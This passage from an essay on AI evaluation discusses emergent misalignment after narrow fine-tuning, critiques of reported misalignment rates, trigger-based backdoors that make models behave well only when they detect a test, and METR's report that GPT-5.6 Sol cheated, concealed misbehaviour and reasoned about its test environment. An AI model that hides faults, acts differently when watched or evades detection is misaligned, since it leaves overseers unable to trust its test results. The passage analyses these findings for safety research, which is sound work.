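Once researchers knew about the effect, they found it elsewhere. Betley and colleagues produced it with sequences that often contained numbers such as 666. Other groups produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. So the first result helped people anticipate later ones, and evaluators now have good reason to retest a model broadly after narrow training on harmful examples.

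It is much harder to forecast how often the effect will appear. Betley and colleagues found it almost absent in weaker models, but Turner and colleagues used other training data to produce it in a model with only half a billion parameters. The rate also rose in all of Betley and colleagues' models trained on insecure code when they were asked to answer in the format of Python code. Some of these models had shown no effect on ordinary questions, so an evaluator who asked only those questions would have missed it.

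Critics think the high rates partly result from such choices. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post about the later work, objects that the largest figures come from questions that were hand-picked or made to resemble the training data. They point to cleaner tests of the model Qwen-2.5, where the rate was only 4% to 6%. This is a fair objection to quoting 20% or 50% as *the* rate, though a rise from zero to 5% would still matter in a system with millions of users.

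*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it more brittle than earlier work had suggested. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on a difference in answer length between the two sets of training data. After the researchers removed that difference, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A forecast that a few good examples would make the model safe would therefore have relied on an incidental feature of the data.

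*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single rate of misbehaviour captures the overall size of the effect fairly well, but that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. A model can also have a low overall rate despite a large change in one particular behaviour. The rate itself depends on who or what judges the answers, what threshold the judge uses, and which questions the evaluator asks.

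### Systems that recognise tests

Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Tests without the trigger would not reveal the problem. The trigger could also be the absence of any sign of testing, in which case the system would behave well when such a sign is present and badly otherwise.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. That doesn't show that the model behaves worse in use. But the rule of three and the forecasts of rare failures both assume that a system follows one stable rule in testing and in use, so that the tests are a sample of what that rule does. If the system follows one rule when it recognises a test and another when it doesn't, the tests it recognises sample only the first rule. As in Santos-Grueiro's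 theorem, repeating those tests gives no information about the second.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that testing before release can't settle whether they have, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.
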